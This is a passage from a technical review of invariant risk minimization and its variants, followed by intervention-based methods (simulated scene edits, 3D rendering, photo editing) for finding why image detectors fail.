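Researchers still use the benchmark. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports results on its seven image datasets, one of which comes from Beery and colleagues' camera traps. Fishr, a 2022 method that makes the spread of gradients similar across environments, averages 70.8% over the seven but 53.6% on the camera traps. In *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, Zuo and Wang (2026) cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models restricted to causal features, or trained for invariance, often failed to beat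 ERM. They also cite Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), who argue that many benchmarks favour ERM because the spurious correlations it relies on still hold in the test environments. If that is right, a tie with ERM on such a benchmark is weak evidence of whether IRM can remove a spurious correlation that fails at test time.

### What the main repairs change

Risk extrapolation, or V-REx, replaces IRM's gradient penalty with one on the variance of the error across environments:

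$$\min_f \sum_e R^e(f) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_e\bigl(R^e(f)\bigr)$$

This fixes the two-bit example. The two training errors are equal only if $w_2 = 0$ or $w_1 = 1.25$. The best predictor with $w_2 = 0$ has a loss of 0.18, and the best with $w_1 = 1.25$ has a loss of 0.28, so a heavy penalty selects the first, which is exact IRM's predictor.

But V-REx can fail when the noise differs between environments. In the earlier regression, the correct predictor, which uses only $X_1$, has errors of 10 and 20. Adding $X_2$, an effect of the target, gives errors of 0.918 and 0.957, which are smaller and closer together, so V-REx would choose the predictor that relies on $X_2$. *RMBRec* (2026), a study of recommender systems, found that V-REx did best of three IRM variants, but noted that it enforces invariance only in the error, not in the representation.

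*Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026) lists two other extensions, the game formulation and the information bottleneck. The game formulation is Ahuja and colleagues' version of IRM, which averages the outputs of one classifier per environment. The goal of training is an equilibrium in which changing only one environment's classifier cannot reduce that environment's error. If the classifiers can take any form, the averaged classifier is then optimal in every environment, as the full constraint requires, and this rules out the bad two-bit solution.

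But an equilibrium may not exist if the representation still contains the unstable bit. When only the stable bit is 1, the best averaged output is 0.385 in one environment and 0.5 in the other, so each classifier's update keeps undoing the other's. This may be why training accuracy swung back and forth in Ahuja and colleagues' experiments.

The information bottleneck penalizes the amount of information in the representation, which addresses a case that even exact IRM can get wrong. Suppose shape always determines the label. Once shape is known, colour does not change the average label in any environment, so a representation that keeps both features satisfies the full constraint. A classifier trained on limited data could then use the colour. The bottleneck favours discarding colour because it adds no information about the label beyond what shape provides. When colour does add information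 in training, as in Colored MNIST, this no longer holds, and the method still needs the invariance penalty. If the bottleneck is too tight, it may also discard useful stable features.

### IRM on text shortcuts

Experiments on text give more favourable results for IRM. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, created shortcuts in three collections of text in three ways:

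- **Label-generated:** they inserted a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", throughout each text, choosing the word that matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- **Confounding:** a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word.
- **Selection:** they inserted nothing, but mostly kept texts in which an existing property, such as length, matched the label.

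They then reversed the shortcut in the test data. Both methods trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model. These are the test accuracies:

| Shortcut | Method | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | ERM | 11.7% | 41.7% | 14.7% |
| | IRM | 67.2% | 79.8% | 72.8% |
| Confounding | ERM | 50.1% | 24.4% | 62.2% |
| | IRM | 63.8% | 69.9% | 69.1% |
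| Selection | ERM | 54.4% | 75.6% | 20.9% |
| | IRM | 72.1% | 83.6% | 70.1% |

IRM won in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On new texts with the shortcut intact, it lost 2.2 to 11.7 points.

The confounding results need checking. In the paper's search over penalty weights, ERM beat IRM on shortcuts caused by confounding at every weight and noise level, on all three collections. IRM's advantage also depended on how well the real content predicted the label. For news topics with a label-generated shortcut, ERM scored 41.0% and IRM 80.2% when 20% of the training labels were wrong. With no wrong labels, ERM scored 80.7% and IRM 73.3%. The researchers chose the penalty weight by accuracy in the reversed environment, which an engineer would not have.

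They also tested a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in short biographies. They sampled the training data so that a person's gender matched the profession's majority 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, and gave 25% of the biographies a wrong label. On people of the minority gender, accuracy averaged 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRM over ten pairs of professions. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, still slightly below chance.

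In all these experiments, the researchers built the environments so that the suspected shortcut varied between them. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work on language inference in which IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, but did better when researchers constructed environments around a known bias. IRM therefore seems most useful when someone already suspects a particular feature.

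### When an unstable feature is worth using

Removing an unstable feature can make predictions worse. Zuo and Wang explain why with a model in which one of the target's causes is missing from the data:

$$Y = C_1 + C_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad X = C_1 - C_2 + \text{noise}$$

All the causes and noise terms are independent and have variance 1. $X$ does not cause $Y$, but it carries information about the unobserved cause $C_1$, so adding $X$ to a model that predicts $Y$ from $C_2$ alone reduces the mean squared error from 2 to 1.5.

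If a new environment adds noise of variance $v$ to $X$, a predictor fitted before the change has an error of $1.5 + v/4$, so using $X$ becomes harmful once $v$ exceeds 2. If the average of $C_1$ shifts instead, $X$ carries some information about the shift and becomes more useful, so no fixed choice of features is best under both changes.

Zuo and Wang's method chooses features separately for each environment. It uses the training environments to learn when each set of features works well, based on summaries of the inputs such as variances and correlations. It then needs only unlabeled inputs to choose features in a new environment. They tested it on 17,379 hourly records of bike rentals, treating each day as an environment and using four weather measurements as features. The method had a mean squared error of 33.78, compared with 35.08 for ordinary regression on all four features. ICP found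 no causes in any of the five test rounds, so it always predicted the average and had an error of 47.44. A more flexible model that adjusted every coefficient to the day had the lowest error, 30.37. On census data, Zuo and Wang's method and ordinary regression differed little.

Unlabeled inputs are not always enough to determine which features to use. Adding noise to $C_1$ makes $X$ more useful, while adding the same amount directly to $X$ makes $X$ less useful. Both changes produce the same distribution of $C_2$ and $X$, so no rule based only on these inputs can choose correctly in both cases. Engineers would need labels or outside knowledge of what changed.

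### Signs that a run has failed

A nearly constant output is the easiest failure to notice. The penalty is close to zero, but accuracy is no better than always guessing the most common label. The cause may be a penalty weight that is too high, or samples that are too small for any predictor to look invariant.

At the other extreme, the model may behave just like one trained with ERM. On Colored MNIST, accuracy above 75% on new images from the training environments would mean that the model still used colour. Engineers rarely know such a limit for real data, but they can check whether the model's predictions differ from those of an ERM model. Training accuracy close to 100% is another warning, because once a network fits every example with high confidence, its gradients and the penalty almost vanish.

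A run like the linear form's in the two-bit example is harder to recognize, because its accuracy looks normal and its penalty is zero. Engineers can expose it by applying Arjovsky and colleagues' comparison of label frequencies at each output to new examples from the training environments. When the model in the two-bit example gives a probability of 65%, the actual frequencies in the training environments are 69% and 75%, a difference that would be clear with a few thousand examples per environment. The check needs no data from the test environment, but like IRM itself, it misses correlations that hold in every training environment.

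Repeating the run with several penalty weights and random seeds can also help. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, calculate how a model's weight on a feature changes with the penalty. For a simplified model and a penalty that behaves much like V-REx's, a feature that the model uses has a weight of size

$$|\beta| = \frac{|s| - \mu}{m + \lambda\gamma}$$

where $s$ measures how well the feature predicts the label, $\mu$ is the strength of ordinary weight decay, $m$ is the curvature of the training loss and $\gamma$ measures how much the feature's behaviour varies between environments. The weight shrinks as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches zero, so a small remaining dependence on a shortcut is not by itself a sign of failure. IRM's path is less regular. Wang and colleagues predict, and find in experiments, that reliance on the shortcut does not always fall steadily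 as the penalty increases. IRM may also show sharp drops at high penalties.

They also find that the penalty damages stable features sooner with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192. Judging by the formula, this happens because chance differences between small samples make even a stable feature appear to vary, which raises its $\gamma$.

If engineers can change the suspected feature in the input, they should measure the effect on each class separately. Grunenwald and colleagues trained models on film reviews in which the name Morgan Freeman usually accompanied positive reviews and Adam Sandler negative ones. Inserting the misleading name reduced ERM's accuracy by an average of 18.6 points. IRM's accuracy, with a penalty weight of 100, fell by an average of only 4.9 points, but that average combined a 14.8-point drop on negative reviews with a 5.1-point gain on positive ones. The IRM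 model still responded to the names, and for positive reviews its response had reversed.

Engineers can learn little about a suspected feature from a failed run. Suppose they suspect that a detector relies on headlights. If IRM training produces a constant output, they have learned nothing about headlights. If it produces a copy of the ERM model, headlights may still be spurious, because their relation to the label may not vary between the training cities or the penalty may be too weak. If the detector relies more on headlights after IRM training, that does not show that headlights are a stable feature. In the two-bit example, IRM training also increases reliance on a feature that is unstable by construction.

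Whatever happened in the training run, comparing how well headlights predict the label in each city can still show that the relation between headlights and the label is unstable. This comparison can't show that the original detector uses headlights.

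## Changing one thing at a time in simulated scenes

Engineers can learn what a particular detector reacts to by building a street scene in a simulator, changing one thing in it and running the detector again. Suppose the detector finds a car at night but misses a truck put in its place. The hour, weather, street lamps and camera are the same in both images, so the swap must have caused the miss.

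Recorded data never allow this comparison, because each recorded scene contains either the car or the truck. A simulator can render both versions, and the effect of the swap in scene $i$ is then a subtraction:

$$\delta_i = Y_i(\text{truck}) - Y_i(\text{car})$$

Here $Y_i$ is 1 if the detector misses the vehicle and 0 if it finds it. Averaging $\delta_i$ over many scenes gives the average effect of the swap in those scenes, without an adjustment formula or a list of confounders. Neither the time of day nor conditions that nobody recorded can confound the comparison, because every scene appears once with each vehicle. The simulator can also put a truck in a daytime street, a case missing from the data when trucks drive only at night.

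The average still depends on which scenes the engineers use. If the detector misses trucks only in the dark, the effect will look large in a set of night scenes and vanish in a set of day scenes.

### Letting a language model choose the change

In *Causal Scene BERT*, Resnick, Litany and colleagues (2022) automated such tests for the detectors of self-driving cars. In their example, a detector missed a truck. The layout of the scene, the weather or light reflecting off a puddle into the camera could each explain the miss. But if the scene was made by replacing a car with a truck in a scene the detector had handled well, the truck probably contributed to the miss. Repeating the swap in many scenes shows whether it consistently makes the detector do worse.

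The procedure has five steps:

1. Describe a simulated scene as a scene graph, which lists the vehicles, pedestrians, weather and camera along with their properties, such as a vehicle's type, position and rotation.
2. Write the graph as a sequence of symbols. The first ten describe the weather, the next five the camera and the next 15 the car that carries it. Every other road user takes up 17.
3. Hide one property and have a masked language model fill it in with a new value.
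4. Render the new scene and score the detector on both pictures.
5. If the score changes by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, count the change as having a large effect. Then group the changes by type, such as "to or from a bicycle", and rank the groups by how often the effect was large.

A masked language model, such as BERT, learns to restore missing words in a text. Resnick and colleagues trained one on scenes instead of sentences, so it proposes values that fit the rest of the scene and is unlikely to put a truck in mid-air. It can change the weather or one vehicle's type, rotation or position, but it can't add or remove anything.

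To score a picture, they multiply the detector's confidence in each box by the box's overlap with the best-matching real object, then average over the boxes. Two boxes, each with a confidence of 0.9 and an overlap of 0.8, give a score of 0.72. If a swap cuts the confidence in one of them to 0.3, the score falls to 0.48, and the change of −0.24 passes the threshold.

With this formula, the test would not register a complete miss. If the detector produced no box for the swapped vehicle, the average over the remaining boxes would still be 0.72. This may be rare in practice, because detectors often produce many low-confidence boxes.

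### The hardest groups

The experiments used CARLA, a driving simulator, and ten versions of Faster R-CNN, a standard detector. To find the hard groups, Resnick and colleagues took a small version that they had trained on 10,000 pictures from one simulated town, and made one change in each of 10,000 test scenes. These are some of the groups with at least 20 changes:

| Change to or from | Share with a large effect | Number of changes |
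|---|---|---|
| Diamondback bicycle | 24.4% | 123 |
| Cloudy and dark | 19.4% | 36 |
| Gazelle bicycle | 18.9% | 122 |
| Crossbike bicycle | 16.5% | 121 |
| Vehicle turned to 178° (facing the camera car) | 15% | 20 |
| Vehicle turned to 121° | 13.0% | 23 |
| Kawasaki motorbike | 6.5% | 92 |
| Cybertruck | 6.4% | 94 |
| Carla Cola (a large vehicle) | 6.0% | 198 |
| Sunny with puddles | 5.4% | 56 |
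| Citroën C3 | 1.6% | 188 |
| Mercedes | 1.0% | 206 |

A change counts if swapping in a bicycle lowered the score or swapping one out raised it. The two ordinary cars at the bottom serve as a control. Swapping them in or out rarely had much effect, so the detector was not simply unstable under any edit.

The evidence on bicycles is solid, with 20 to 30 large effects for each model. The evidence on rotations is thin, because the 15% figure represents only three scenes out of 20. Resnick and colleagues suggest a cut-off for hard groups between 6.0% and 6.4%, which separates the Cybertruck from the Carla Cola. But 6.0% is 12 scenes out of 198 and 6.4% is 6 out of 94, so chance could easily reverse their order.

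They checked the ranking by training four detectors on separate sets of pictures and testing them on scenes rich in each group. They measured performance by average precision (AP), which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and produces fewer false boxes. As the ranking predicted, the detectors did very badly on bicycles, poorly on the rotated vehicles and well on the two ordinary cars. Unexpectedly, the detectors also did well in cloudy, dark scenes.

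Chance may explain that exception. Across all groups, 10.2% of changes had a large effect, so we would expect about four of the 36 changes to or from cloudy darkness to have one, and seven did. The two measures also treat confidence differently. AP depends on the order of the confidences, not their size, so if darkness lowered them all equally, the score would fall but AP would stay the same.

The study was not a hard test of the main advantage of interventions. Resnick and colleagues chose the weather of each scene at random, so vehicle type and weather were unrelated in their data. Sorting ordinary test results by weather and vehicle type might have produced a similar list. Interventions would have a greater advantage over sorting in scenes copied from a real city, where trucks, darkness and rain occur together.

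### Plausible changes and arbitrary ones

Resnick and colleagues prefer plausible changes because a detector has limited capacity, and learning to recognise flying cars could leave less of it for likelier scenes. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random changes of the same kind. For example, if the language model had changed a vehicle's type, they gave that vehicle a random type instead.

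Random changes had a large effect more often, in 13.2% of cases compared with 10.2%, a difference too large to be chance with 10,000 scenes. They attribute this difference to random changes producing scenes unlike those in the training data, which people would then have to sort through before retraining. For the Mercedes, the rate rose from 1.0% to 3.8%.

The same three bicycles ranked highest either way. Resnick and colleagues also criticize random changes for ranking the Carla Cola above the Cybertruck, but the rates were 8.1% of 210 and 6.8% of 176, again too close to rank.

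Plausible changes can make it harder to find a cause, because the language model picks values that suit the rest of the scene. If it had been trained on data from a city where trucks drive only at night, it would propose trucks mostly in night scenes. Each before-and-after comparison would still be valid, but the "truck" group would contain mostly night scenes and the "car" group mostly day scenes, so comparing the groups would again confuse vehicle type with time of day. The model would also almost never propose a truck by day, the scene that could separate the two explanations.

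Engineers could therefore make random changes to learn what the detector reacts to, then use the language model to judge which of the resulting failures are likely on the road.

### Retraining on the hard groups

Neither more data nor a larger network did much for the hard groups. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary pictures helped a lot, but progress then slowed sharply, and with 85,000 pictures detectors of every size still struggled with those groups.

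Adding pictures from the hard groups worked much better. On ordinary test scenes, 250 of these pictures improved the detector as much as 20,000 additional ordinary pictures. For Diamondback bicycles, Resnick and colleagues found that no amount of ordinary data they tried matched the benefit of group pictures. *Causal BERT*, an earlier version of the study by Resnick, Litany and colleagues, reports a gain of 30 AP points on these bicycles.

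A stronger baseline is to collect hard scenes without identifying why they are hard. Resnick and colleagues ran the detector on 150,000 random scenes, picked 10,000 with low scores and added those to the training data. AP on bicycles rose from below 30 to at most 43, while adding bicycle pictures raised it above 50. But on rotated vehicles the simpler approach did better, reaching the high 50s compared with the low 50s for targeted data. Knowing which group is hard therefore helps mainly when engineers collect data for that group.

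Better results after retraining do not confirm the cause of a failure, because adding pictures from any one vehicle group improved the results on all the others. Even Cybertruck pictures helped with bicycles. Resnick and colleagues do not explain this. Part of the reason may be that they made every group, for both training and testing, by changing three to six vehicles in a scene to the same type. Training on any group may therefore have accustomed the detector to such scenes.

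Resnick and colleagues used ordinary training (ERM) throughout. Other methods protect weak groups by reweighting the data, resampling it or adding a penalty. They object that these methods require the groups to be specified in advance, which engineers could do only after a search like theirs, and that the methods treat a weakness without finding its cause. They do not name IRM here, and cite Arjovsky and colleagues only for the remark that an exact cause is hard to find even in simple settings. But the objection partly applies to IRM too, because someone has to supply suitably varied environments. A search by intervention could suggest which features to vary.

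### Why the exact cause stays open

Replacing a car with a truck takes one edit to the scene graph but changes several things in the picture. The truck has a different size, shape and colour, casts a different shadow and hides more of what is behind it. The subtraction gives the combined effect of all these differences.

The bicycle result has the same problem. Resnick and colleagues point out that the score may drop because the detector is bad at recognising bicycles, or because the car had been hiding another vehicle that now comes into view. In the second case, the swap changes the correct answers as well as the picture, because their simulator counts an object only if at least a fifth of its box is visible, and replacing a car with a bicycle can bring a new object above that threshold. They also blame the Cybertruck's poor results on its size, which causes errors in the labels of partly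 hidden objects, so some of the detector's apparent failures may be labelling errors.

To narrow down the cause, engineers could first score the swapped vehicle and its neighbours separately to see which one the detector misses. If it misses the truck, they could paint the truck the car's colour, shrink it to the car's length or clear the space behind it, and rerun the detector after each change.

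*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents software for this kind of investigation. The user supplies 3D models of objects and lists properties to vary, such as pose, background, size or surface. The software renders the combinations and records how an image model responds. Leclerc and colleagues used it to test a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

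Researchers noticed that the network recognised a coffee mug less often when the inside was visible. Mugs in the training photographs usually contain coffee, so they suspected that the network relied on the contents. For each viewpoint, they kept the mug fixed and rendered different mixtures of water, milk and coffee inside it. The prediction stayed the same for all mixtures in only 20.7% of viewpoints. The network was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. More water shifted its predictions towards "bucket", and more milk towards "cup" or "pill bottle". The test took one researcher less than a day.

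In another experiment, Leclerc and colleagues separated surface from shape by covering objects such as a teapot and a hammer in the skins of seven animals, including a zebra and a crocodile. The network's accuracy fell by 90–95% on pictures it had previously classified correctly, and its answers usually matched the skin rather than the shape. An exception was a pitcher, which it most often classified as a vase, perhaps because the vases in its training data have such varied surfaces that it had to learn their shape.

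The tests can also show that a plausible guess is wrong. Across 408 backgrounds, the network recognised a mug best in front of skies, fields and mountains and worst in front of indoor and city scenes, even though mugs are usually indoors. Accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose, which suggests that clutter mattered more than whether a mug belonged in the scene.

### When two causes act together, or either is enough

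Changing one thing at a time can miss a cause altogether. Suppose a detector misses 4% of cars and 30% of trucks in the same scenes. The cars are short and dark, and the trucks are long and white. These invented miss rates show two ways in which length and colour could be responsible:

| Vehicle | If either property is enough | If both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Short and dark (the car) | 4% | 4% |
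| Short and white | 30% | 4% |
| Long and dark | 30% | 4% |
| Long and white (the truck) | 30% | 30% |

If either property is enough on its own, neither repainting the truck nor shortening it changes the result. Engineers who start from the truck and undo one property at a time would conclude that neither property matters. If both are needed, engineers who start from the car would make the same mistake, because neither painting it white nor lengthening it changes the result.

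Testing from both ends solves the problem when there are two properties, but not always when there are more. If any two of three properties are enough to cause a miss, undoing one leaves two that still cause it, and adding only one to the car doesn't cause it. Every one-at-a-time test then comes out negative. Only testing combinations will find the cause, and the number of combinations doubles with each added property.

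Real models do react to combinations of features. Leclerc and colleagues found that their network usually recognised an orange enlarged to twice its size, but not when the orange was in front of one particular mountain landscape. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2024) describes a Faster R-CNN detector that mistook a black sports car, partly hidden by a green SUV, for a boat. Either showing more of the sports car or changing its colour corrected the error, so in that scene the error required both the colour and the degree of occlusion. The background may have contributed too, since the researchers had asked the image generator for cars driving near a lake.

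Boreiko and colleagues used an image generator instead of a conventional simulator. They arranged two cars on a map, computed how the cars would look from the camera, and had the generator fill in the road and background. They made 1,200 scenes this way, with nine pictures of each. The generator can also vary details that were meant to stay fixed, so a single pair of pictures is weak evidence. Taking the median over the nine pictures reduces this problem.

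They then scored detectors from 0 (full confidence in a well-placed "car" box) to 100 (no such box). YOLOv5x6 had the best average precision on a standard benchmark, but it scored 31.5 on these scenes, much worse than Faster R-CNN's 11.2. Sports cars were the hardest type for Faster R-CNN, at 14.6, and coupés the easiest, at 7.3. Like Resnick and colleagues' groups, car types differ in several properties at once, so we can't tell from these figures whether a sports car's height, outline or something else makes it harder to detect.

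Resnick and colleagues also made a second change in 60,000 scenes. Switching to cloudy darkness and then swapping in a Kawasaki motorbike had a large effect in 62.5% of 72 cases. Separately, the two changes had large effects in 19.4% and 6.5% of cases, so the combined rate would be about 25% if they acted independently.

There is reason to doubt this apparent strong interaction. The first pair without a weather change ranked only 113th and still had a rate of 41.3%, and it seems unlikely that more than a hundred pairs each interact strongly. Resnick and colleagues say they don't know why the rates are so high, and note that the language model's second changes had drifted away from realistic scenes. To measure an interaction properly, engineers would have to apply each change alone and then both together to the same scenes, and calculate $\delta_{AB} - \delta_A - \delta_B$.

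### Sufficient and necessary causes of a single failure

Removing a cause does not always prevent its effect. If two arsonists each drop a match in a forest and one match is enough to start the fire, removing either match alone would not prevent it. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce actual causality, a theory of what caused a particular event rather than what tends to cause such events.

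The method was applied to a simulated car whose neural network steers it around obstacles. A sufficient explanation of a crash is a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track, where every obstacle in the set is needed. The search counts a crash as reproduced only if the car hits the same obstacle as before, because a crash elsewhere is a different event. It also excludes any obstacle the car had not yet seen when it crashed, since that obstacle cannot be part of the explanation.

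In scenes with 15 obstacles, the smallest sufficient sets contained a median of three. Finding them by trying every combination took a median of 1,152 simulations. A guided search that first tested 200 random combinations, to estimate which obstacles mattered most, needed 399 and found equally small sets. In scenes with six obstacles, however, trying every combination took only 64 simulations, fewer than the 200 the guided search used for its initial estimate.

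A sufficient set helps engineers reproduce a crash but may not show them how to prevent it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds the necessary explanation, a smallest set of obstacles whose removal from the full scene changes the outcome. In the paper's example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, but so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone therefore does not prevent the crash. Removing 1 and 3 together does, although these two obstacles alone would not cause it.

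A search for sufficient sets starts at the car end of the truck table and adds the truck's properties, while a search for necessary sets starts at the truck end and changes them back. If either length or colour is enough, each is a sufficient set by itself, and the only necessary set contains both. If both are needed, each is a necessary set by itself, and the only sufficient set contains both.

Yaacov and colleagues tested their search on two driving simulators, with 100 crashes on each of 15 kinds of track. In every setting, it needed fewer simulations than trying combinations in order of size, though sometimes only slightly fewer, such as 324 instead of 340. They then looked for a similar scene without the crash by moving only the obstacles in the necessary sets. In almost every setting, this found a scene closer to the original than random changes or an earlier method did.

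Both definitions are weaker than their names suggest. A sufficient set causes the crash when everything else is absent, but putting another obstacle back could make the car take a safer path. Removing a necessary set only has to prevent the original crash, so the car may hit something else instead.

The definitions also don't account for how large a change is. In *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026) address this by letting obstacles move as well as disappear, and by preferring changes that prevent the crash with the least movement. For a missed truck, this could mean preferring slightly darker paint to a different vehicle.

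These studies explain crashes rather than missed objects. To apply their definitions to a detector, engineers would need a neutral value for each property, equivalent to the empty track. An obstacle can be removed, but a truck must have some length and colour, so the explanation will depend on which vehicle the engineers choose for comparison.

### From the simulator to the road

An intervention in a simulator shows how a model reacts to rendered images, but the model may react differently to real ones. Leclerc and colleagues tested this using 3D models of a real studio room and several objects. Their software searched for poses in which the network was right or wrong. For each object, they picked five scenes that the network got right and five that it got wrong, rebuilt them in the real room and photographed them, using a phone app to match the position. For 85% of the photographs, whether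 the network was right or wrong matched its result in the simulation.

Guessing would give 50% agreement, so the simulator was clearly informative. Agreement tended to be lower for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill, whose surfaces are hard to render. But the test checked pictures one at a time, while an intervention compares two. If each picture has an independent 85% chance of matching its simulated result, both will match only about 72% of the time.

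Overall accuracy in the simulated scenes also differed from accuracy on real photographs. On plain white backgrounds, the network recognised the simulated bowl in 17.5% of pictures and the lemon in 100%, whereas on ImageNet photographs it scored 84% for bowls and 76% for lemons. Each class had only one 3D model, and an odd-looking bowl can make the whole class seem hard to recognise. An engineer drawing conclusions about trucks should therefore use several 3D models of trucks.

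To check the effect of occlusion, Boreiko and colleagues cut cars out of real photographs, slid one in front of another and compared the detectors' results with those on generated pictures. The average rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 means an identical order. This supports their findings on occlusion, though the error rates could still differ, and the check did not cover colour, car type or background.

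Resnick and colleagues made no such comparison. They trained and tested their detectors in CARLA, so the detectors were used to rendered images, but the weaknesses found are those of detectors trained only on CARLA's streets. They attribute the trouble with bicycles to the rarity of bicycles in the data, and the trouble with turning cars to the layout of the town. A detector trained on real roads will have learned from a different mix of objects and street layouts. If tested in CARLA, it might also miss a truck simply because the truck looks artificial. Swapping one rendered vehicle for another does not remove that problem if one of the 3D models is less realistic than the other.

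## Changing objects and backgrounds in real photographs

Without a simulator, engineers can still intervene by editing photographs. They can remove an object, put it on a different background, or have an image generator draw two scenes that differ in one respect. But a photograph has no scene graph, so an edit may change more than the engineers intended. Editing also leaves traces, and the model may react to these instead of the suspected feature.

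### Controlling for traces of the edit

The simplest way to remove something from a picture is to black it out. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out ImageNet photographs one small square at a time and gave the results to a standard image network. The network's answers soon changed, even when the researchers started with the least relevant squares. The answers also drifted towards "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton", so the network was probably reacting to the pattern of black squares. Engineers who blacked out the road behind a truck could therefore mistake a reaction to the black patch for a dependence on roads.

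Training the network on pictures with half the squares blacked out reduced the problem, but engineers would then be testing a different network from the one that failed. Jain and colleagues found a better solution for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and can run with some of them left out. The transformers' predictions mostly stayed the same even when large parts of the image were removed this way.

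Editing tools that fill the gap left by a removed object with plausible scenery leave subtler traces. *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?* (2026) lists shifts in colour tone and resampled texture as normal side effects of its edits to street scenes.

The most important control is therefore an edit of the same kind that should have no effect. Suppose a detector misses 10% of trucks in the original photographs and 28% after engineers paste the trucks onto beaches and fields. If it also misses 16% after they paste the trucks onto other roads, only 12 of the 18 extra points are due to the kind of background. The effect of the feature is the difference between the two edited versions:

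$$E[Y(\text{edit})] - E[Y(\text{control edit})]$$

where $Y$ is again 1 for a miss.

One control for object removal is to run the picture through the same editor with an instruction to change nothing. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports that removing an object shifted models' answers more than this control did. A stricter control is to remove an irrelevant object of similar size, because this also leaves a hole that the editor must fill. For generated pictures, the unaltered version should come from the same generator as the altered one. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) regenerated its unaltered examples for this reason.

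Engineers also have to check that each edit did what they asked. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) counts an edited X-ray as valid only if the output is usable, the requested change is there, nothing else has changed and the image has no visible flaws. Two readers judged a sample of 240 requests without knowing which method had produced each image.

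Automatic checks are cheaper but can be lenient or discard many pictures. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) required edits to change more than 10% of the target region and less than 30% of the rest, so the background could still change considerably. In the object-removal study, only 35.5% and 41.1% of candidate pictures from its two sources passed the filters. Its results therefore apply to pictures with a small object that an editor can remove cleanly.

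### Removing objects to find a dependence

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, introduced SPIRE, a method that uses such edits to find and repair a dependence. They trained a network to list the objects in photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes in which people have outlined each object. To test whether the network relied on one object to recognize another, they took photographs containing both, covered the suspected object with a grey box and counted how often the network's prediction about the other object changed.

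Covering the people in photographs with tennis rackets changed the network's answer about the racket 63% of the time. The study tested about 2,700 pairs of objects and flagged the 29 for which the answer changed at least 40% of the time. Across all pairs, a grey box changed the answer in 10% of cases on average, so a general reaction to grey boxes is unlikely to explain the flagged pairs. However, this comparison does not control for the size of the boxes, and a box over a person holding a racket is large and close to the racket.

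Unedited photographs gave independent support. The network recognized 86.6% of rackets in pictures with people but only 41.2% in pictures without. Rackets pictured without people may be smaller or partly hidden in a bag, but such differences between photographs cannot explain why covering the people changes the network's answer. The grey box used to cover them might, but the unedited photographs contain no box, so the two results together are stronger evidence than either alone.

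A search for correlations would not have revealed some dependences. People appear in 54% of all the photographs and in 54% of those with toothbrushes, yet the network relied on the presence of people to recognize toothbrushes. The presence of a cat also made the network less likely to predict a tie. Conversely, when Plumb and colleagues created strong correlations between 13 pairs of objects, networks showed little sign of relying on five of these correlations.

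### Replacing the background: ContextShift

In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested how detectors respond when familiar objects appear in new surroundings. From 4,952 COCO photographs, they made a dataset of 131,885 images. Some were unedited copies. In the others, they moved, rotated or resized an object, or replaced the background with a plain colour, a gradient or noise. They also pasted objects onto photographs of real places, creating these images during the test. They tested Faster R-CNN, Deformable DETR, D-FINE, RF-DETR and YOLO26M, which represent the main designs in use.

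To choose the places, they needed a measure of how well an object suits a scene. They ran another detector on about 1.8 million photographs of 365 kinds of place and counted which of 80 kinds of object appeared where. From these counts they computed the normalized pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(o,p) = \frac{\log_2 \dfrac{P(o,p)}{P(o)\,P(p)}}{-\log_2 P(o,p)}$$

Here $P(o)$ is the share of photographs that contain object $o$, $P(p)$ the share that show place $p$, and $P(o,p)$ the share with both. The value is 0 if the object and place are unrelated, positive if they occur together more often than expected by chance, and negative if they do so less often. For example, if an object is in 2% of photographs and a place is in 1%, they would appear together in 0.02% by chance. If they appear together in 0.5%, the value is 0.61. In the study's data, pizza scored 0.87 with a pizzeria,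 about 0 with a pub and −0.18 with a Zen garden.

The measure counts only what a detector found, so if that detector overlooks objects in unexpected places, such pairs will seem rarer than they are. Matrices built from the five tested detectors correlated with the original at 0.68 to 0.78, but those detectors may have the same weakness.

The main test used 1,079 photographs with a single labelled object, each pasted onto 30 backgrounds that ranged from unsuitable to highly suitable. These are the changes relative to the original photographs, averaged over the range of compatibility:

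| Detector | Missed objects | False detections | All detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90.2% | −60.8% | −44.2% |
| D-FINE | +151.5% | −33.2% | −31.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | +227.1% | −41.8% | −34.9% |
| RF-DETR | +183.9% | −53.2% | −42.9% |
| YOLO26M | +158.6% | −47.8% | −36.3% |

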